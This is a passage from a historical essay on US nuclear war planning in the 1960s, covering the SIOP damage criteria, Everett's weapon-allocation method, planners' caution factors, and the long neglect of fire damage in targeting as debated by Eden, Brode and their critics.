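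The staff could lower the required damage if the forces could not achieve it, and raise it for certain targets if there were weapons to spare. Because the requirement changed with the supply of weapons, nobody could use it to determine how many were enough. When SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, the Pentagon's commands had committed 3,419 weapons to it, not counting the forces that NATO's commander coordinated with the plan. The staff expected 3,711 by December. According to Burr, planners assigned about 80 weapons to the greater Moscow area.

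The guidance for SIOP-64 raised the damage goal for the most important nuclear targets to 95 percent and kept it at 90 percent for everything else. Before rounding to whole weapons, that increase takes 30 percent more weapons per target. The guidance also limited the damage expectancy at any DGZ to 95 percent unless the target had the highest priority. In its June 1964 review, the Joint Staff conceded that such high percentages might not be an economical use of force and recommended more specific instructions. The National Security Archive found no explanation of why the drafters considered 95 percent necessary.

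In the same review, officers took diminishing returns into account when the numbers were extreme enough. They judged that killing 30 percent of China's population, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" effort because 84 percent of the Chinese lived in the countryside. After the thirty largest cities, each additional weapon achieved much less. So they suggested relaxing the goal for China from fifty cities and 70 percent of industrial floor space to thirty cities, 50 percent of industrial floor space, and the deaths of 30 percent of the urban population.

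### Dividing up a limited stock

What the Joint Staff did for China, a mathematician would do for the whole target list. Give each target *i* a worth *v*, let *p* be the chance that one weapon destroys it, and let *N* be the number of weapons available. The task is to choose the number of weapons *n* for each target so as to:

maximize the sum of *v*ᵢ × [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ], with the *n*ᵢ adding up to no more than *N*

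An invented example has three targets, and *p* is again 0.6. The table shows how much worth each successive weapon is expected to destroy.

| Target | Worth | First weapon | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber base | 100 | 60 | 24 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Headquarters | 40 | 24 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Fuel depot | 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With six weapons, the best plan is to use each one where it adds the most expected points. Three go to the base, two to the headquarters and one to the depot, for an expected 133 points out of 150. A planner who applied a 90 percent requirement to each target in order of priority would give three weapons to the base and three to the headquarters, for an expected 131 points, and would have none left for the depot. He would need nine weapons to meet the requirement for all three targets, and the extra three would raise the expected total only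 from 133 to 140.

Allocating weapons among three targets is easy, but a list of a thousand has far too many combinations for anyone to compare. Hugh Everett, better known for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, worked on military problems of this kind for the Pentagon. His *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) gave a simple way to handle each target separately. The analyst sets a minimum gain for each added weapon, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds weapons to a target as long as the next one gains more than that minimum. The example uses six weapons when the minimum is 5 and three when it is 10. The analyst adjusts the minimum until the total matches the number of weapons in stock.

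The chosen plan destroys the most value possible with the number of weapons it uses. If another plan destroyed more value with no more weapons, it would have had a higher score after subtracting the penalty for weapons used, and the analyst would have chosen it instead. This proof doesn't require smooth curves or fractions of weapons, which made the method practical for real forces.

The method's one weakness is that, for some stock sizes, no price gives a plan that uses exactly that number of weapons. This happens when the first few weapons on a target achieve little and later ones achieve a lot, as they might against a city whose defenders can shoot down the first arrivals.

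The JSTPS finished SIOP-63 the year before Everett's paper came out, and none of the documents described here shows the staff using his method. The officers went down a priority list and, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained to Kennedy, scheduled weapons against each target until they had the assurance they wanted. The Chiefs also said that the effort matched the worth of each target, so the planners did give worth some weight. But Everett's method makes an analyst examine what the last weapon assigned to a target achieves, which a fixed percentage conceals.

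Like the search for DGZs, Everett's method takes its inputs as given. If an analyst values the fuel depot at 100 instead of 10, the plan puts as many weapons on the depot as on the bomber base.

### Using weapons and buying them

The SIOP was an operational plan for using weapons the United States already had or would soon receive. Force-planning studies, such as SAC's 1956 study, examine how many weapons the country should buy. Study 2009 was partly a force-planning study too, since it was meant to determine the smallest number of targets the United States had to destroy to prevail, and the forces needed to destroy them. Under McNamara, officials sized the force by "assured destruction", the ability to retaliate by destroying, for example, 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities.

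Glenn Kent, who helped create the SIOP as an Air Force colonel, insisted on the distinction in *Thinking About America's Defense*, his 2008 memoir, published by the research organization RAND. In late 1960 the Army and Navy were disputing the staff's assumptions about weather, Soviet air defences and the hardness of factories. Kent proposed treating these disputes as irrelevant. The plan listed which weapon went to which DGZ, and its only purpose was to make the best use of the available forces.

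On Kent's advice, General Power invited the Army and Navy to propose changes to that list and accepted every one, including five from the Navy. He could then tell Thomas Gates, who was still Secretary of Defense, that nobody disputed the plan itself. By Kent's account, this won the argument, and Gates pushed the approval through.

Kent told the story almost fifty years later as his finest achievement as a colonel, so he may have made it neater than it was. If he is broadly right, the question of whether the attack was excessive was declared a separate issue at the meeting where senior officials might have settled it.

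The separation was also hard to maintain in practice. If the plan's criteria call for three weapons per target and the forces can supply only two, the shortfall looks like a reason to buy more. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, inspected the plan in November 1960 and suspected that the criteria had created "unjustified additional 'force requirements'".

People use "overkill" to describe both the total number of weapons in the SIOP and the number assigned to each target. The total depended mainly on the size of the stockpile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that every weapon system due to become ready during the plan's life already had a target. The damage criteria affected how many weapons planners assigned to each target. With lower criteria, planners could have covered more targets with the same weapons or kept some in reserve.

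### Why the planners used so many

At the start, the staff's ground rules of September 1960 required planners to use "only the number of weapons required" for the desired destruction and to rely on realistic probabilities. Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated these rules to the Joint Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Several factors worked against the rules.

Small allowances for caution compound quickly when probabilities are multiplied. Suppose that five factors each have a best estimate of 0.93, and a cautious officer lowers each one to 0.88. The calculated chance of success for one weapon falls from 0.70 to 0.53, so a 90 percent chance of destroying the target requires four weapons instead of two. Rounding up to whole weapons exaggerates the increase, but if the best estimates were right, four weapons give a 99 percent chance of destruction, which is more than the requirement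 called for.

General Power defended this habit in a dispute over how much darkness and bad weather would reduce the odds. According to Strategic Air Command's history, he said it was better to err on the pessimistic side about American capabilities. General Twining had written in 1959 that any error in judgment about winning a general war should be "on the safe side". The history lists several such disputes, mostly over a few percentage points. For SIOP-62, planners took off 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles of flight through unknown defences, another 1 percent for every 100 miles at low level because of unknown hazards, and 5 percent for bombs that failed to explode.

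For SIOP-63, Power halved the first deduction and dropped the second. On these three factors, the chance for a bomber that flew 500 miles at low level through unknown defences rose from 86 to 92 percent. The planners became less cautious in this respect, yet the number of weapons in the plan went up, so caution can explain why a particular target received four weapons instead of two, but not the total.

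Kent's memoir gives a good example of caution from a few years later. American intelligence suspected that the Soviets were building missile defences at about 40 sites around Tallinn, in Estonia, and estimated that an interceptor had a 20 to 80 percent chance of success. The JSTPS assigned five warheads to each site, 200 in all. Three analysts from McNamara's office called this ridiculous, and the Air Force's chief of staff told Kent to show they were wrong.

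In his RAND memoir, Kent imagines an attack with 1,000 warheads against sites that each have 15 interceptors, and calculates how many warheads get through to other targets. The column below for an 80 percent chance of interception shows his results. The other two columns use lower chances, including the 65 percent that the planners in Omaha had used.

| Warheads sent to each site | Get through if interceptors work 80% of the time | 65% | 20% |
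|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 610 | 880 |
| 1 | 602 | 723 | 938 |
| 3 | 684 | 794 | 879 |
| 4 | 696 | 789 | 840 |
| 5 | 694 | 770 | 800 |

At 80 percent, four or five warheads per site is about right, as Kent claimed. He thought planners should prepare for the worst case, and his answer holds up on that principle. At the planners' own 65 percent, three would have been better. At 20 percent, five per site is worse than ignoring the defences. Intelligence analysts later concluded that the Soviets had built the Tallinn system to shoot down aircraft, in which case all 200 warheads would have been wasted.

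McNamara's analysts had objected to the number 200 and to the 90 percent requirement behind it. Kent says he expected them to attack his assumption of 15 interceptors per site, but they refused to get into "a numbers game" with him and the matter was dropped.

**SAC's interests.** The figures give some support to Admiral Johnson's recollection that overkill helped SAC's budget. SAC supplied 84 percent of the weapons committed to SIOP-63, so a plan that needed more weapons mostly needed more of SAC's. Its representative on the staff also argued for larger deductions on missile warheads, bombs, unknown defences and low-level flight, but he opposed any deduction for weapons destroyed before launch. That deduction would have counted against bombers on known airfields and in favour of the Navy's submarines.

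All of this is consistent with SAC protecting its position. But Power, its commander, overruled SAC's own representative on the missile warheads, the low-level hazards and the losses before launch, and compromised with him on unknown defences. If SAC had acted purely from self-interest, we would expect it to have won more of these disputes. The other services had their own interests too. A shorter target list would have suited the Navy, whose submarines carried few missiles. Self-interest probably made SAC slow to question high requirements, which is a less serious charge than inventing them.

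When Eisenhower accepted the optimum mix, he also approved a minimum assurance of 75 percent. Study 2009 had concluded that forces providing 75 to 90 percent assurance should deter the Soviets. Eisenhower therefore bears some responsibility for the breadth of the attack, but he hadn't asked for 97 percent assurance on any target. The Joint Chiefs and the staff in Omaha supplied the higher figures.

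The president's instruction was flawed because it set a minimum but no maximum. Staff officers obeyed it by delivering 85 percent, and would also have obeyed it by delivering 99 percent. The guidance for SIOP-64 later set a maximum of 95 percent, but exempted the highest-priority targets. On this point, the record supports the view that the planners followed badly written instructions.

The best argument for the planners is that a Soviet first strike might have destroyed many of their weapons before launch. If it destroyed half of them, the chance of success for each weapon assigned to a target in the worked example would drop from 0.6 to 0.3, and three weapons would give only a 66 percent chance of the required damage. A force that looked excessive in peacetime might have been barely adequate after such an attack.

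Yet planners did not include this reasoning directly in their calculations for SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the plan had no specific factor for the survival of bases, and that planners had instead assigned each target forces from different kinds of base. The plan's structure provided insurance against the loss of forces. According to the ground rules that Blouin and Ingelido passed on, the alert force had to heavily damage the main targets on the assumption that the Soviets would destroy the rest of the force. If the rest survived, it would strike many of the same targets again.

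Power did not decide to account for weapons lost before launch when assigning weapons until SIOP-63. A staff study finished around the same time found that enemy action was the largest cause of such losses, which suggests that the omission had been serious. The Pacific commander objected to the change. He wanted planners to use the loss factor when they estimated the attack's results, not when they decided how many weapons to assign.

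His objection matters because the United States might have struck first. The guidance for SIOP-63 provided for two preemptive attacks after a warning that the Soviets were about to launch, and required planners to favour the largest retaliatory attack wherever the options conflicted. In a preemptive attack, the Soviets would have destroyed few or no American weapons on the ground, so the spares planners had added to replace those losses would have exploded too.

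## Why fire damage was left out

The last factor in the SIOP planners' formula is the probability that a weapon does the required damage once it explodes, which they estimated from blast alone. If fire would have destroyed targets that blast left standing, the planners underestimated this probability and may have assigned more weapons than they needed. How many more depends on how far fire reaches, how reliably it starts and whether the target can burn.

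### What fire adds

In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) imagined an attack on Washington in which a 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. In Burr's summary, the blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings. At Pentagon City, less than a mile away, the overpressure would be 36 pounds per square inch, roughly what the Hiroshima bomb produced at ground zero. Heat would ignite paper, wood and furniture over a much larger area. Within tens of minutes, these fires would merge into a mass fire covering 40 to 65 square miles, which Eden expects would kill everyone inside it.

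Burr also gives the fire's radius as 3.5 or 6.4 miles, but the second number must be a mistake. A radius of 3.5 miles gives an area of 38 square miles, which fits the lower estimate, but 6.4 miles gives 129, twice the upper estimate of 65. That upper estimate needs a radius of about 4.5 miles, so 6.4 may be 4.6 with its digits swapped.

Writers on the subject also use two different estimates of how much fire adds, one for the amount of damage and one for its radius. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that mass fire would double the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that researched weapons' effects, put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes a similar line from Eden's book, about a firestorm extending "two to five times farther than blast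 damage".

The difference is large, because area grows with the square of the radius. A fire that reaches twice as far as the blast burns four times the area, and one that reaches five times as far burns 25 times as much. A radius only 1.4 times as long is enough to double the area. If damage is roughly proportional to area, Eden's conservative estimate is well below the bottom of the agency's range.

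Fire also matters more as weapons get bigger. The reach of blast grows with the cube root of yield. Heat spreads out over the surface of an expanding sphere, so in clear air the heat that falls on each square foot depends on the yield *W* and the distance *R* like this:

heat per square foot ∝ *W* ÷ *R*²

The distance at which a curtain catches fire grows with the square root of yield, though absorption by the air reduces it. Blast from a 300-kiloton weapon reaches 2.7 times as far as blast from the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, and its heat reaches up to 4.5 times as far. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed Eden's book for *Physics Today* in April 2005, gave the specialists' rule of thumb that blast is the main effect from tens of kilotons up to perhaps 100, and that larger weapons are mainly useful for setting fires. He added that Hans Bethe had published maps of the difference in 1950.

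Many of the fires would start indoors. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, heat that comes through windows ignites beds and overstuffed furniture, which must burn hard for 10 to 20 minutes before the whole room or house is alight. The blast wave arrives after most of the heat and blows out some of these fires. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) explains that the blast also starts other fires by breaking gas lines and stoves. If enough buildings burn at once, the rising hot air draws in hurricane-force winds at ground level, which feed the fire with oxygen.

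### How blast became the only measure

Eden traces the neglect of fire to before the Second World War, when American airmen adopted precision bombing. They planned to destroy specific targets, such as factories, so they wanted to know how much blast each kind of building could withstand. Each later step made that question easier to answer, and knowledge of fire damage fell further behind.

The focus on blast began with the study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Harold Brode, the physicist who later built a model of nuclear fires, described this in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), a letter defending Eden's book. He says the US Strategic Bombing Survey was told to measure the blast damage and relate it to the bombs, and several of the people who wrote the survey were annoyed that fire had got in the way. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, and Brode says their records agree with modern predictions.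 So the government had data on fire from the start, but it didn't build a targeting method on them.

The people who built the targeting method were civil engineers who knew how structures respond to sudden loads. Brode notes that no comparable fire experts took part. By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had vulnerability numbers for blast, and the nuclear tests of that decade helped them refine the system.

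On 17 March 1953, the blast from a nuclear test called Annie destroyed a wooden house in Nevada, and photographs of the destruction became famous. According to Burr, the testers had made the house highly fire-resistant because they wanted to measure blast. This was sound experimental practice, since a fire would have destroyed much of the evidence of what the pressure wave did. But such a test could only add to what the planners knew about blast.

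According to Frankel and his co-authors, blast and shock had "healthy funding" because officials thought they were the main causes of damage and were easier to calculate. Fire received less attention because it was hard to quantify. Brode spent the first decades of his career on blast, largely because of the emphasis on physical damage. Only about a tenth of the more than 1,000 American nuclear tests were meant to study weapons' effects.

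The government knew about fire damage. American bombers had burned Tokyo and other Japanese cities in 1945, before the atomic bombs. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers, shows that research continued after the war. In 1950 the Defense Department issued a manual for civil defence officials called *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks*. In 1967 the Office of Civil Defense held its fifth annual meeting of fire researchers, some of whom were modelling how fire spreads through cities. Even the Air Force's Physical Vulnerability Division, which studied the strength of targets, produced a technical memorandum on urban fire spread.

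This suggests the planners knew about the problem, which fits Eden's argument quite well. Civil defence officials expected to fight fires, so they paid people to study them. The targeting analysts had to state the odds of destroying a building, and they already had a method for estimating those odds.

### The warnings and the reply of 1961

In July 1952 the RAND analysts Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset studied what a five-megaton bomb would do to a city. They concluded that "a firestorm must be expected" as far as four miles from the explosion, and RAND's briefings on the study reached President Truman. According to Burr, RAND nonetheless concentrated strongly on blast, and most of its work reinforced that focus.

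The RAND estimate was also much lower than Eden's. Its four-mile radius covers about 50 square miles, roughly the area Eden expects fire to cover after an explosion with about a seventeenth of the yield. The two calculations probably made different assumptions about the height of the explosion and the weather. A planner who had both would still have known that fire was likely, but not how much fire damage to count.

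Five years later, senior diplomats were still learning about nuclear weapons mainly in terms of blast. In March 1957 a State Department briefing for Christian Herter, then Under Secretary of State, called blast the "primary destruction agent" for buildings. It also listed the energies needed to ignite wood and paper, and recommended taking cover from the heat. Burr points out that in Eden's scenario, people sheltering in basements would have no protection from the heat or carbon monoxide.

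When the JSTPS finished its first plan in late 1960, three senior officials objected to the omission within two weeks:

- On 23 November Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had his military assistant write to General Power. The letter warned that counting only blast had perhaps raised weapons requirements "unrealistically", and that nobody had tried to apply the effects of heat to target planning.
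- On 25 November George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that the staff had neglected heat, the fires it would cause and fallout.
- On 4 December Admiral Burke wrote to the Navy's senior officers that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms".

Burke also complained that the damage to some facilities in Hiroshima would not have met the criteria for SIOP-62, even though they could no longer operate and were never repaired. If he was right, a burnt-out factory with its frame still standing might have counted as needing another weapon.

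Gates sent his own memorandum to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day the administration left office. The Joint Chiefs circulated it a week later with excerpts from Kistiakowsky's.

The staff in Omaha discussed fire in *Damage Criteria*, a study dated 3 June 1961. Reviewers cut most of the study before its release, but the passage on fire survives. The analysts said that the spread of fire depended on several conditions, and they compared Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, with Nagasaki, which in their view did not. They concluded that firestorms were "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions" and "may or may not occur."

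Some of this was correct. Ordinary bombs had caused firestorms in Germany, so nuclear weapons were not special in that respect. Whether Nagasaki had a firestorm is still disputed. Eden follows the physicist Theodore Postol, who argues that a mass fire occurred there and that the valley's sides and upward slope acted like a fireplace and its flue. Frankel and his co-authors also count Nagasaki as a firestorm. However, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima as the generally agreed cases and does not include Nagasaki.

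The staff's conclusion is harder to defend. The planners estimated the probability that a bomber would arrive and that its bomb would explode, and they made deductions even for hazards they could not identify. They could have made a similar rough allowance for fire, but they left it out of the formula, which had the same effect as setting fire damage at zero.

Assuming zero fire damage was pessimistic about destroying the target, which fits General Power's rule that planners should err on the pessimistic side about American capabilities. But the assumption also understated how many civilians the attack would kill, and could make a smaller attack look inadequate even if it would have been enough.

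### The Brode–Small model

From the late 1970s, Brode and his colleague Richard Small at Pacific-Sierra Research, a California contractor, tried to calculate fire damage instead of counting it as zero. They began with a March 1980 review of the physics of large urban fires, written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Defense Nuclear Agency then paid for a series of studies, including *Fire Damage and Strategic Targeting* in June 1983.

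The JSTPS had reasoned that a fire's spread depends on too many things to predict. Brode and Small answered that a nuclear explosion "ensures a very large number of ignitions" at once, so the spread of any one fire matters much less. They thought planners could predict fire damage "with useful consistency" despite the weather and civil defence, and about as reliably as blast damage.

Fires are easier to predict across many buildings than in a single one. Suppose each building in a district has a 5 percent chance of catching a fire that takes hold. Nobody can say whether a particular building will ignite, but a block of 100 buildings has a 99 percent chance of at least one such fire, and a district of 10,000 will have about 500, give or take a few dozen. These figures assume that the fires start independently, which is not quite true. Rain or thick haze would lower the odds for every building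 on the same day, and adding more buildings would not average out that effect.

By 1989 Brode and four co-authors had described, in two volumes, a method for estimating fire damage to urban and industrial targets. It covered fires that heat starts directly, "disruption fires" that begin when blast breaks flammable or electrical equipment, and the spread of both. According to the catalogue of his papers, Brode later fitted fire into the same kind of code that analysts already used for blast, with 288 worked examples and a computer program listing. An analyst could then have looked up a target's vulnerability to fire much as he looked up its vulnerability to blast.

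Brode and Small also predicted that fire would do "more complete and permanent damage" than blast. Presidents and their advisers would not have to change any objectives to account for fire. If the guidance called for moderate damage to steel-framed buildings in a large city, fire would meet that goal more thoroughly than blast.

### Colley's decision

Brode won supporters, but the targeting agencies kept putting off a decision. Zimmerman (2005) gives examples from Eden's book in *Book Review on Fire*, his reply to the book's defenders. Officials asked whether the differences in damage were large enough "to warrant the time and cost", and they repeatedly wanted another year of work. In 1988 Brode received a letter saying that fire predictions were still a long way off.

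In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the JSTPS, cancelled further research. Burr reports that Colley did not believe anyone could predict fire and thought a combined system for fire and blast was unnecessary. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", an extra that made everything worse but that nobody particularly needed to measure. He also said the staff didn't need fire because the attack was already so devastating.

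Unpredictability and lack of need are separate reasons for leaving out fire damage, and the second would have applied even if Brode's model had been perfect. The second reason makes sense for an officer whose job is to make sure that an attack does enough damage, because once the blast calculation shows that it does, he doesn't need to count any additional damage from fire. But someone asking whether half the weapons would be enough needs to know how much damage fire would add. Nothing in Colley's remarks suggests that he saw asking that question as part of his job.

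Work on fire damage did not stop completely. The Nautilus Institute lists a fire guide that Brode wrote for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in August 2000, and a review of fire damage that he presented at a workshop in Albuquerque in September 2004. He titled his notes on that workshop "You Can't Get There from Here". Burr mentions signs that the Pentagon took more interest in mass fire in the late 1990s, but the documents are still classified.

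### Can anyone predict a nuclear fire?

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich make the most serious case against Brode's model. George Ullrich had been deputy director of the Defense Nuclear Agency, which paid for the fire research. The three write that the Pentagon spent years trying to develop a reliable tool for predicting fire and that the attempts "were all judged failures", but they do not say who judged them or by what standard. Brode thought his own model had succeeded, and Zimmerman, who was hostile to Eden, conceded that Brode had "convincingly demonstrated that the technique worked well enough".

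One reason to side with the sceptics is that fire damage depends on details that blast damage does not. An analyst can estimate blast damage from the weapon's yield, the distance and the type of structure, but for fire damage he also needs to know what is inside the buildings and what the weather will be. The National Academies committee lists four conditions that researchers have proposed for a firestorm: at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the structures on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second (about 8 miles an hour) and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres.

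The fuel condition alone would rule out much of the United States. The American figures below average the fuel over open ground as well as buildings, and the wartime figures may not be calculated the same way.

| Place | Fuel, in kilograms per square metre |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, 1943 | about 156 |
| Proposed minimum for a firestorm | 40 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 39 |
| American industrial land | 44 |
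| American commercial land | 24 |
| American residential land | 13 |

The American figures come from a 1991 inventory. A 1982 estimate that Small co-wrote put American city centres at 234 to 625 kilograms, so the experts' inputs differed by a factor of ten or more. A 2021 study of Washington, which the committee cites, found between 3,200 and 37,900 kilograms of fuel per person, depending on land use. Eden's circle around the Pentagon would include areas near both ends of that range.

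The National Academies committee also warns that rubble can bury fuel. By one estimate, collapsed buildings may reduce the early fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases. Models of fire spread often don't match observations, and nobody knows how much firefighters or modern fire-resistant buildings would help. In its chapter on weapons' effects, the committee notes that tall buildings add to the uncertainty by shielding what is behind them from the heat. It concludes that the common assumption in climate studies, that every explosion over a city causes a mass fire, is unlikely to be true.

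That weakens the claim that firestorms are certain, but it settles less about targeting than it seems to. The minimum of 40 kilograms of fuel comes from Hiroshima, which had the least fuel of any firestorm researchers knew of. No one knows whether a city with 30 kilograms would have burned the same way. Where the conditions for a firestorm are missing, the usual alternative is a conflagration, a fire that moves with the wind, which the committee says can develop more easily. The difference matters a great deal to climate scientists because it affects how high the smoke rises. A factory in the path of either fire is likely to burn, but planners have trouble knowing which factories are in the path of a conflagration.

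Frankel and his co-authors make a similar distinction. They think nobody can predict fire precisely enough for a particular target, but they accept that analysts could make "a statistically meaningful estimation" of what fire adds to the overall destruction. Brode may therefore have been wrong to think that planners could treat fire like blast for a single factory or headquarters, but even his critics accept that an estimate was possible for a whole city.

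How defensible the omission was also depends on the date. Zimmerman argued in his review that the first reliable calculations of mass fires appeared in the 1980s. According to Eden, Brode thought planners could have included fire as early as 1948, 1954 or 1958. Brode is probably right that rough estimates were possible, since RAND made one in 1952, but a rough estimate did not give analysts a method they could apply to thousands of installations. In 1961 the JSTPS could fairly have said that it had no good number for fire damage, but that excuse was much weaker by 1990.

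There may have been no method for predicting fire damage for so long because it was studied less than blast. If experts had spent thirty years studying only fire damage, with the bombing survey's records and a large test programme, they might have found blast hard to predict. Brode agrees with Eden that the first targeting plans might have looked different if the government had put as much effort into fire as into blast. Zimmerman replied, in part, that there were too few tests of weapons' effects and that nobody could run large experiments in the open air after the test ban treaty of 1963. The treaty explains the slow progress after 1963, but not the choice of what to measure in the 1950s.

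### Quarrels over Washington and Hiroshima

Zimmerman also thought that Eden had chosen an example that made fire look worse than blast. In his first review he got the example wrong, describing a 100-kiloton explosion on the ground, and he later apologized. He kept his point about height. To compare blast from two weapons fairly, an analyst scales the height of each explosion with the cube root of its yield:

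*h*₁ ÷ *h*₂ = (*W*₁ ÷ *W*₂)^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. A weapon twenty times as powerful should therefore explode at about 5,000 feet, where its blast would do moderate damage over a much wider area. At 1,500 feet, the blast hits the Pentagon harder but reaches less of the city.

Brode replied that a planner might well want the lower height because it would put about 140 pounds per square inch on the Pentagon, which has several floors underground. Eden had given the same reason in the article's opening, writing that a planner might choose a near-surface burst against such a massive structure. Lefkowitz quotes this opening in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*. The height is reasonable for an attack on the Pentagon, but the ratio of fire to blast in that example shouldn't be applied to an attack on a city.

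Zimmerman claimed that blast had destroyed a far greater area of Hiroshima than fire. Frankel and his co-authors share his doubts about prediction, but they report that fire damage extended well beyond the area of damaging blast, and that the firestorm destroyed 4.5 square miles and two-thirds of the city's buildings. The answer depends partly on what counts as blast damage, since windows break much farther out than walls collapse, but for destroyed buildings the evidence favours Eden.

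### Habit or interest

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduces Eden's article with the claim that, by ignoring fire, war planners "were able to demand" a far larger arsenal than necessary. That can suggest a motive, and Zimmerman's review accused Eden of believing in a government conspiracy, where he saw only overworked officials and inertia. Eden (2005) answered in *Book Review on Fire* that the book argues against a conspiracy and that organizational interests do not explain the neglect of fire. Brode doubted there had been a conspiracy and thought he would have noticed one. In his reply, Zimmerman partly withdrew the charge but insisted that the book made the targeting agencies look like scoundrels.

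Frankel and his co-authors also argue that people who worked on nuclear weapons had good reason to include fire damage, because counting it would make each weapon look more effective. That is true for a planner who has too few weapons for his targets. But a command that wanted more bombers and missiles could justify buying them more easily if each weapon looked less effective.

A letter from February 1957 casts doubt on the idea that everyone simply failed to see the problem. In it John Morse, a Navy captain working for the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticized planners for overlooking "bonus" effects. The study found that smaller weapons could do the required damage if planners counted all the effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. He mentioned fallout, not fire, and his letter is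 the only evidence that Burr offers for the episode. But if Morse was right, someone understood what extra effects meant for weapons requirements and didn't want the analysis to circulate, which would fit Rosenberg's account of a contest for power better than Eden's account of an honest mistake.

Planners treated damage from a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse the same way. Frankel and his co-authors describe several attempts to predict that damage for particular targets, and the Pentagon eventually classed it as a "bonus effect" too. A general habit of leaving out whatever analysts could not calculate for a single target would explain both omissions without any prejudice against fire. That habit would still be a blind spot in the sense used here, because the calculation was meant to find out how much damage an attack would do.

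### Where counting fire would have saved weapons

Leaving out fire damage mattered more for some targets than for others. Suppose the blast from one weapon destroys 20 square miles of ordinary buildings. The table shows how many weapons are needed to cover three invented targets, ignoring overlap and any spares planners would add.

| Target | Blast only | Fire doubles the area | Fire reaches twice as far | Fire reaches five times as far |
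|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out city, 160 square miles | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Compact city, 15 square miles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buried missile silo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting fire damage reduces the number of weapons needed only for the spread-out city. The compact city already needs only one, and a surface fire doesn't damage a missile under a heavy concrete lid. Runways don't burn, and Morse noted that Air Force planners wanted a high probability of cratering them.

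Against a single building, counting fire damage could at best save one extra weapon. In the worked example from the previous section, a weapon had a 0.7 chance of arriving and a 0.85 chance of doing the damage if it arrived, so a 90 percent requirement took three weapons. If fire made the damage certain, each weapon would still have only a 0.7 chance of arriving, but two would be enough, giving 91 percent. Planners could omit the third weapon only if fire did the damage in about 85 percent of the cases where blast failed. Given what the National Academies committee says about fuel and wind, few planners would have promised that for a particular factory.

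If each of the 151 or so city DGZs in SIOP-62 received the plan's average of 3.1 weapons, cities took about 470 of its 3,267 weapons. Halving that number would have saved about 235 weapons, or 7 percent of the plan, and cutting it to a quarter would have saved about 350, or 11 percent. The actual saving could be higher, because barracks, depots and headquarters outside the cities can burn too, or lower, because some of the weapons assigned to cities were spares in case others failed to arrive.

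This is much less than Eden's claim that the government built far more weapons than its war plans needed. And under the 1961 rules, the planners would probably have aimed the spare weapons at other targets, since they had a target for every weapon due to be ready.

Fire could have made more difference to SIOP-63, because the Joint Chiefs sized the plan's reserve force by the share of urban floor space that force had to damage. Frankel and his co-authors think analysts can make broad statistical estimates of fire damage, and a calculation of floor space across a hundred cities is an estimate of that kind. If fire had doubled the area that each weapon destroyed, the reserve might have been little more than half as large. Frankel and his co-authors accept that fuller assessments of damage, including fire, "might support lower arsenal levels".

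By the time Brode had a usable method, the Soviet Union kept many of its missiles in hardened silos, which were among the targets American planners most wanted to destroy. Counting fire damage would not have reduced the number of warheads assigned to those silos. Colley therefore had less to gain from a fire model in 1990 than General Power would have had in 1961, when the Soviet Union had few missiles and most targets were above ground.

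## What the computers did and did not do

Planners left out fire damage without needing a computer to do so. Analysts had settled on blast damage by the early 1950s, and in 1960 the officers in Omaha still did most of their targeting by hand. The Air Force had implied otherwise when it argued that whoever kept the target list needed powerful computers. In the autumn of 1960, while the staff was writing SIOP-62, the Navy and the White House each looked into what the computers were doing.

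### Two inquiries in 1960

Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn, who worked for Admiral Burke, started the Navy inquiry that put the computers' share of SAC's targeting at less than 5 percent. According to Burr, the inquiry showed that SAC relied on its staff to handle data manually. It also mentioned some of the "fixed factors" that went into the machines, including an average yield of 3.8 megatons per weapon, about 253 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

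The 3.8-megaton figure looks too high. Burr cites Fred Kaplan's totals of 7,847 megatons for the full force and 2,164 for the alert force. Those totals average 2.4 megatons per weapon for the full force and 1.3 for the alert force, based on the number of weapons in the April 1961 plan. If the machines used 3.8 megatons to place DGZs, they overstated the average alert weapon's blast radius by a factor of about 1.4. The plan was still changing, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing figures from different dates. But an overstated radius would have produced too few aiming points, so a wrong number in the machine would not necessarily have led to overkill.

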